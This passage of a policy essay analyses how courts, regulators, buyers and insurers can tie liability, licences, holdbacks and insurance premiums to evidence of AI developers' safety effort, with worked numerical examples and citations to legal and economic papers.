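The regulator should first define, in writing, a good result and a unit of effort. For a red-team test, the definition should include how long the testers search, what access they have and how the test is scored. A unit of effort might be ten people working on safety for a year.

The regulator should then run pilots to find out how often each test is wrong. *BARC-Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether AI agents had acted unsafely, and three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the regulator should hide the verdicts in its own pilots. If a judge got 10% of red-team results wrong in each direction, the information score would fall from 0.67 to 0.42.

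The experiment suggested earlier, in which teams do different amounts of safety work on copies of one model, would measure the effect of effort directly. Better signals tend to need fewer trials. With the error rates used earlier for accidents, detecting a gap would take about 10 trials at each level of effort for verified records (if the teams also kept records for an auditor to inspect), 16 for the red team, 70 for the interpretability audit and 110 for the evaluation.

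A regulator can check a safety test more cheaply by planting flaws and seeing whether the test catches them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared 13 models, including three versions whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Two of those three always ranked among the four least safe. But a careless developer's model will usually have some safeguards, so a test that catches only models with none may miss it. The regulator should plant small flaws as well as large ones, and add invented entries to safety logs to see whether auditors notice.

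Pilots can't fully reproduce how a company behaves, so the regulator should also compare real developers whose safety spending it knows. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing, staff and other costs. It puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on staff at $2.9 billion, but doesn't separate safety from other work. Because public accounts won't be enough, the regulator would have to require an audited figure for safety spending.

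Publications are a poor substitute for that figure. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to classify each company's research by title and estimate what share was about safety. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. A company can also do a lot of safety work without publishing any of it.

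There are only about ten frontier developers, so any comparison will be imprecise. A regulator can get more data by following each developer over several years and checking whether its results change after its safety budget changes. The regulator should publish a range for each input and treat two signals as tied if plausible input values would reverse their order.

Finally, the regulator should repeat the estimates once fines or payments depend on the results. If faking raised the share of careless developers with acceptable records from 30% to 62%, verified records would be no more informative than the unadjusted evaluation. The regulator would then need a better way to inspect the records.

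## Tying the evidence to liability, licences and payment

The best evidence also depends on what a principal will do with it. A court acts after harm, so it can use everything investigators have found, but it can't collect more in damages than the developer has. A regulator that grants licences has to decide before anyone knows whether the model will cause harm. A buyer or insurer can set the timing by contract, but only with developers that want its business.

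### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. The court needs to know whether the model caused the harm and how large it was, and can ignore safety budgets and logs. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care, so the court also needs evidence of the developer's care.

In the earlier example, care cuts the yearly risk of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%, which prevents an average of $20 million of harm a year. A strictly liable developer that can pay in full saves the same amount by being careful, so it has the right incentive even if the court knows nothing about its effort. A developer with only $100 million saves $4 million. A court can strengthen the poorer developer's incentive by excusing developers that seem to have been careful.

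Demougin and Fluet (2004), in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, worked out when a court should find fault if it wants the strongest possible incentive for such a developer. They had first stated the result in *Preponderance of Evidence* (2002). Let p_H and p_L be the chances of an accident with high and low care, and let f_H(x) and f_L(x) be the chances that investigators then find evidence x. The developer should pay whenever

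p_L · f_L(x) > p_H · f_H(x)

The developer should pay if an accident followed by the observed evidence is more probable under low care than under high care. In civil cases, common-law courts use a similar test, the preponderance of evidence, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

Attaching liability to evidence x adds p_L · f_L(x) to a careless developer's chance of paying and p_H · f_H(x) to a careful one's. The incentive to take care depends on the difference between their total chances of paying. The court should therefore attach liability to every x that widens this difference and to no others.

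Suppose investigators grade a developer's safety logs after an accident. The percentages are invented.

| Grade of logs | Share of careful developers | Share of careless developers | Accidents with this grade per 10,000 years of careful development | The same for careless development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50% | 5% | 50 | 25 |
| Good | 30% | 10% | 30 | 50 |
| Patchy | 15% | 25% | 15 | 125 |
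| Bad | 5% | 60% | 5 | 300 |

Good logs are three times as common at careful developers as at careless ones, but accidents are five times as common at careless developers. A developer that has an accident is therefore still more likely to be careless than careful even if its logs are good, so the court should excuse only developers with excellent logs.

| Who pays after an accident | Yearly saving from care | Average yearly payment by a careful developer |
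|---|---|---|
| Every developer (strict liability) | $4.00 million | $1.00 million |
| All except those with excellent logs | $4.25 million | $0.50 million |
| Those with patchy or bad logs | $4.05 million | $0.20 million |
| Only those with bad logs | $2.95 million | $0.05 million |

The best rule improves only slightly on strict liability. Even if the court never made a mistake, a developer would save at most $5 million by being careful, because that is all a careless developer would expect to pay. So better evidence can't make liability a sufficient incentive for a developer that could do far more damage than it can pay for.

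### What the court should leave out

The rule ignores how careful developers usually are. If 90% of them were careful and the court took this into account, it would excuse even developers with patchy logs, because 13.5 accidents with such logs would come from careful developers for every 12.5 from careless ones. Only developers with bad logs would pay, and the amount a developer saves by being careful would fall from $4.25 million to $2.95 million. The 90% figure is the same whatever a particular developer does, so a court that relies on it weakens the reward for being careful.

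However, the court would decide fewer of these cases wrongly, about 18% compared with 34% under the rule that gives the strongest incentive. Demougin and Fluet suggest that courts in continental Europe may require more certainty than common-law courts because they put more weight on avoiding such errors.

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, a later paper by Demougin and Fluet (2007), uses the same reasoning to support excluding evidence of a defendant's reputation and its involvement in similar past cases. Penalties for repeated incidents could still fit this rule, because an earlier incident can show that the developer knew about a particular fault and left it unrepaired, which is evidence of how careful it was this time. A court could hear the evidence for that purpose without treating it as proof that the developer is generally careless.

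### When the developer can pay in full

The strongest incentive for care can be too strong. If the developer in the example had $500 million, every saving in the second table would be five times as large. Under a rule that excuses only excellent logs, taking care would save the developer $21.25 million but prevent only $20 million of harm. The developer might then buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Excusing good logs too would reduce the saving to $20.25 million, which is close to the value of the harm prevented.

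*Liability Rules under Evidentiary Uncertainty* (Fluet, 2006) proves a general version for an injurer that can pay damages and can choose any level of care. The court should find fault only if carelessness is more likely than due care by some margin. The margin is right if an outsider who knows only that the developer won its case would estimate that the developer took exactly the care the law requires. If the evidence is very weak, no margin works, and only strict liability produces the right amount of care.

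These results suggest that a court should ask for less proof when the harm is much larger than the developer's assets, and for more in smaller cases. But Deffains and Fluet (2012) find that when injurers also care about their reputation, a stronger standard than preponderance produces the most compliance. One reason may be that a finding of fault damages an injurer's reputation more under a stronger standard, because it is better evidence of carelessness. In the example, a careless developer is 9.5 times as likely as a careful one to be found at fault if the court excuses only excellent logs, and 60 times as likely if the court counts only bad logs against the developer.

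### Industry custom and compliance

A developer will often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do, or that it followed a published standard. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that American courts usually ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Following industry practice isn't enough if the whole industry takes too few precautions, as in the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*. Compliance with a good standard can help persuade a court that the developer took reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive.

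Under the rule above, compliance should be a complete defence only if the evidence of it is more than five times as likely with care as without, because accidents are five times as likely without care. The table uses the illustrative percentages from the ranking of signals, on the assumption that an accident doesn't change them.

| What excuses the developer | Likelihood ratio | Yearly saving from care |
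|---|---|---|
| Nothing (strict liability) | – | $4.00 million |
| Self-reported documents in order | 1.06 | $0.45 million |
| Verified records in order | 2.67 | $3.30 million |
| Verified records in order, and the model held off a red team | 8 | $4.18 million |

A complete defence for developers with the right documents would remove almost nine tenths of the incentive to take care. Even verified records would be too weak by themselves. The last row applies only if the two kinds of evidence are independent, so a log of the same red-team test would not qualify.

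Departing from industry custom is stronger evidence of carelessness than following it is of care. If nearly all developers test for a certain fault and one didn't, that developer was probably careless, but a developer that ran the test has shown only that it isn't the worst.

Choi also considers a more lenient standard, customary care, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A professional who follows any established school of practice meets it, even if other schools disagree. Choi argues that this standard may suit AI because developers' methods are still changing and experts don't agree on which are reasonable. Applying it would also bring experts into court to explain what developers actually do. But a handful of companies could set a low custom and then rely on it. Courts could still penalise obviously unacceptable practices.

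### Evidence under the EU's product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since victims don't have to prove carelessness, evidence about how the model behaves matters more than evidence about how many people worked on it.

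The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Besides presuming a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence, courts will presume one if

- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows it is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it, for example because the technology is too complex. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

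Demougin and Fluet give a reason for penalising silence. A defendant with helpful evidence would probably have produced it. In one of their examples, some incomplete evidence points slightly towards care if both sides are equally likely to have the rest, with carelessness 0.90 times as likely as care. If the defendant has the rest 80% of the time and the victim only 60% of the time, that ratio rises to 1.15, so the same evidence points towards carelessness. The better-informed side should therefore tend to bear the burden of proof, and in an AI case that side is usually the developer.

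The EU's disclosure duty covers only evidence that a defendant has, so it could reward a developer for not keeping logs unless another law requires them. Courts must also keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, which might delay a victim who doesn't know what to ask for.

The directive has no general defence for developers that followed the rules. Obeying the law excuses a manufacturer only if it caused the defect. Breaking a safety rule can hurt a manufacturer's case much more than following one helps it. This fits the earlier estimate that missing safety documents are stronger evidence than good ones.

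A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This test is objective, so a developer can't use the defence merely because it chose not to look. It also can't avoid liability on the grounds that the defect appeared after release if the cause was its own software update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

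One provision lets courts consider a product recall when deciding whether the product was defective, so a developer might hesitate to withdraw a faulty model. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, except property and data used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. It cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

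### The case for negligence and the case against

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose AI models, partly because developers can't charge for all the benefits their models bring. Suppose a carefully built model would still cause $100 million of harm on average, and would bring $300 million of benefits, of which the developer could collect only $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $50 million, so it wouldn't release the model even though the benefits exceed the harm. Under negligence, it would release the model, because a developer that took reasonable care wouldn't have to pay for the harm.

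Strict liability works better than negligence if the benefits are small. Suppose the same model brought only $60 million of benefits, including the developer's $50 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would still profit from releasing it, although the model did more harm than good. Strict liability would stop the release, provided the developer could pay for the harm.

Negligence also requires courts to decide how much care was enough, which is difficult when experts disagree. Ramakrishnan would help victims with a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, such as breaking into a company's computers, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This resembles the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions.

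Supporters of strict liability argue that it forces the party with the best information to act on that information. Choi replies that this fails if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, in which case strict liability is only a penalty. Those who think AI isn't ready for public release may welcome the penalty.

Like fines for reported incidents, both kinds of liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks. Ramakrishnan considers liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for this reason, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. A court could help by counting a missing safety investigation more heavily against a developer than an honest investigation that found a fault, so long as the developer then acted on the finding.

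The right rule also depends on whether customers can prevent harm. If a hospital can check an AI diagnosis, making the developer pay for every error gives the hospital less reason to check. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model the choice between developer and customer liability when nobody else can see how much the developer invested in accuracy. Making the customer liable gives it the right incentive to check, but gives the developer no reason to invest. They find that customer liability is better only if the customer's checks are essential, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough without them.

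A court could consider both parties' care, but it would then need evidence from both. For an AI error in a hospital, that would mean keeping the hospital's record of checking the AI's answer as well as the developer's test results. In Fluet's analysis, the court should require less convincing evidence to find the injurer careless than to find the victim careless.

Lawmakers haven't settled the question either. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for such rules to return, while centre-right members said the EU's AI Act was enough. In the United States, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others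 misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Licences

A licensing authority can't wait for accidents before judging a new model, so it has to rely on evaluations, red-team tests, audits and records of the developer's work. A lack of accidents isn't evidence of safety if nobody has used the model yet.

The authority should use unadjusted results to decide whether a model is safe enough, including any improvement that came from greater capability. When deciding how closely to supervise the developer, it should adjust for capability and look at verified records. It also has more reason than a court to consider the developer's history, because it is trying to predict harm as well as reward care.

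The simplest licence has a pass mark. Suppose a model must score 80 for its developer to receive a licence worth $50 million. One more unit of effort adds 2 points on average, and the score has a standard deviation of 4.

| Expected score before the extra effort | Increase in the chance of passing | Value of the extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.7 percentage points | $0.8 million |
| 80 | 19 percentage points | $9.6 million |
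| 90 | 0.5 percentage points | $0.2 million |

A developer scoring near the pass mark has a strong incentive to work harder, while one far below it may give up and one far above it can relax. With graded conditions, the authority could instead allow each developer more customers as its score rose. If each point were worth $1 million and a unit of effort added two points, that effort would be worth $2 million to all three developers.

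Graded conditions take longer to administer, and they give every developer a reason to tune its model to the test. Grading also shouldn't let good results in one area make up for a catastrophic danger in another. A regulator could therefore set a minimum safety standard for the gravest dangers and grade everything above it. It might first allow a developer to serve 1,000 vetted customers, then expand the licence as evidence comes in, including repair times and near misses.

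A licence can also set conditions on safety work itself. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, Measure 8.2 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check spending against records, but what counts as "appropriate" is open to dispute. If a licence had required a specific share of computing power for safety work, a shortfall like the one at OpenAI's superalignment team would have been a clear breach.

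### The federal proposals of late 2026

The United States has no federal licence for frontier AI, but two proposals from Anthropic would give the government some power to stop a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would let the government block risky training, and might also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

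Officials deciding whether to block training would have no finished model to test, so they would need results from earlier models and partly trained versions, and records of how the developer responded to past warnings. Evaluators inside the company could watch the developer create those records, which would make them harder to fake. The waiting period would provide time for testing, but officials couldn't treat it as proof that anyone had used that time well.

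Some critics think Amodei's plan goes too far. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Fixed costs are a reason for concern, because a $5 million testing programme would cost a company with $50 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion only 0.05%. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but not those trying to reach the frontier.

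Safety advocates think the other proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, doesn't go far enough and is weaker than the main bill already there. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes the proposal, which Politico had published. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

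The standard of proof could matter more than any test the bill requires. Suppose that delaying a model would cost $200 million and prevent a possible $100 billion catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the risk of that catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. If a court required the government to prove a 10% risk, officials couldn't act until the risk was 50 times that threshold. A high standard protects developers from officials who would block a model for political reasons. But under this bill the government would have to prove its case with evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. Unlicensed evaluators would make that harder, because a developer could choose a lenient one.

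### Holdbacks and warranties

A buyer can tie payment to safety evidence without waiting for a new law by using a holdback, which means keeping part of the price until the developer meets agreed conditions. Suppose a hospital holds back $2 million for a year. The developer's incentive depends heavily on which evidence the hospital chooses. The first three rows of the table use the illustrative percentages from the ranking, and the last uses a yearly accident risk of 1% with care and 5% without.

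| Condition for releasing the $2 million | Average gain from being careful |
|---|---|
| Verified records in order | $1,000,000 |
| Evaluation passed | $200,000 |
| Self-reported documents in order | $100,000 |
| No serious incident in a year | $80,000 |

The hospital already has the money, so it doesn't need to recover anything from a developer that later goes bankrupt. But the hospital would save $2 million by finding fault with the records, so an independent inspector should decide whether the developer has met the condition.

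A warranty is a promise that certain facts are true, with a payment if they aren't. A developer might promise to repair every serious fault within 30 days or pay $5 million. If careful developers keep this promise 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, a careful developer will pay $250,000 on average and a careless one $2 million. The buyer can collect without proving harm or waiting for an accident, but needs a way to discover faults the developer has concealed.

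A developer can also promise to cover its customers' legal costs, as Microsoft has done for paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, such a promise can commit a developer to invest more in avoiding infringement, because it will bear the cost of failure.

Contracts are particularly useful where liability law leaves gaps. A business whose AI agent loses money may have no claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and Choi notes that American courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely economic losses. A contract can cover those losses, but it can't take away rights that the directive gives to injured people.

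### How far buyers' demand can go

Buyers want safer AI, but the price they pay may not fully reward a developer for providing it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) describes a market in which the provider of a model first decides how much safety data to collect. Each company that uses the model then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for consumers. More data makes accidents less frequent, but each addition helps less than the one before.

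The provider may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose a safety measure costs the provider $6 million and saves four customers $2.5 million each, or $10 million in total. If the provider can capture only half of that saving through higher fees, it loses $1 million by adopting the measure. The customers would do better to buy the measure jointly, for example by writing the same safety condition into their contracts and sharing its cost.

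The model also predicts that a provider will invest more in safety if it charges a subscription instead of a fee per unit of text. Subscriptions don't discourage customers from using the AI more, so the provider earns more from making it safer. When the provider does more safety work, its customers may do less of their own, but total safety work doesn't fall.

These predictions apply to common errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and treats all customers as alike. Its analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement. Under that assumption, a minimum safety level never reduces investment, but one that is too strict may make the provider leave the market.

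More importantly for hidden effort, customers in the model know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. Real buyers usually don't know this, so they can't pay extra for the investment. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, where buyers can't see the investment, only liability gives the developer a reason to make it. Verified evidence could bring real markets closer to the first model by showing buyers the investment before they agree on a fee.

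### When insurance makes developers more careful

Insurance usually weakens the incentive to take care, because somebody else pays for the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines when insurers can more than offset this effect. Insurers can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. They can also inspect developers, fund safety research and leave developers to pay part of each claim. The paper's author works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

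Suppose the law requires the developer with $100 million, which could cause $500 million of harm, to buy insurance for the full amount. Suppose also that the insurer expects half of all developers to be careful and sets each premium equal to the average claim. The table shows how much a developer would save by being careful.

| What the premium depends on | Premium after a good result | Premium after a bad result | Average yearly saving from care |
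|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | – | – | $4.0 million |
| Nothing (every developer pays the same) | $15.0 million | $15.0 million | $0 |
| Self-reported documents | $14.7 million | $18.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Verified records | $10.5 million | $20.6 million | $5.1 million |
| Effort itself, if the insurer could see it | $5.0 million | $25.0 million | $20.0 million |

Insurance that relies on a company's own documents would almost eliminate its incentive to take care. Insurance that relies on verified records would make the incentive stronger than it would be without insurance. If the developer also had to pay the first $50 million of any claim, its saving from taking care would rise to about $6.5 million. A perfectly informed insurer could restore the full $20 million saving, even though the developer has only $100 million, because the insurer would charge in advance for the whole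 risk.

The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance it can lose only its $100 million, so it expects to pay between $1 million and $5 million a year, much less than most of these premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends requiring insurance by law only for catastrophes and leaving routine risks to the market. It finds that regulation by insurance has the most potential for disasters that harm people other than a product's users, since customers already punish companies for many product failures.

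The paper favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally one owned by its policyholders (a mutual). Developers in a mutual would share the cost of one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to demand good inspections. The requirement would exclude pure captives (insurers that a company owns to cover only itself) because the company would then be judging its own safety.

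Critics of regulation by insurance cite insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers, or that encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. A single insurer would have less reason to underprice, but without competitors it might also inspect less carefully. A mutual's owners might agree to be lenient with one another. A regulator should therefore recheck some of the insurer's inspections, as it would an auditor's.

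### Which evidence for which consequence

The table sets out the choices. "Exclude" means that the evidence shouldn't determine that particular consequence, though it may still be useful for another.

| Consequence | Best evidence | Evidence to exclude | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm and what caused it | Safety budgets, logs and policies | The developer can't pay for a disaster |
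| Negligence | Verified records of what the developer knew and did before the accident | General reputation, how careful other developers are, and compliance that careless developers can easily achieve | Developers avoid investigating risks |
| Licence | Red-team tests, unseen evaluations and verified records from before release | A new model's lack of accidents, and promises that nobody has checked | Developers do just enough to pass |
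| Holdback or warranty | Verified test records and repair times, or a count of common errors | A short period without a serious accident | Buyers have little reason to prevent harm to strangers |
| Insurance premium | Verified records and independent tests | Questionnaires that developers fill in themselves | Premiums don't reflect care, so developers take less of it |
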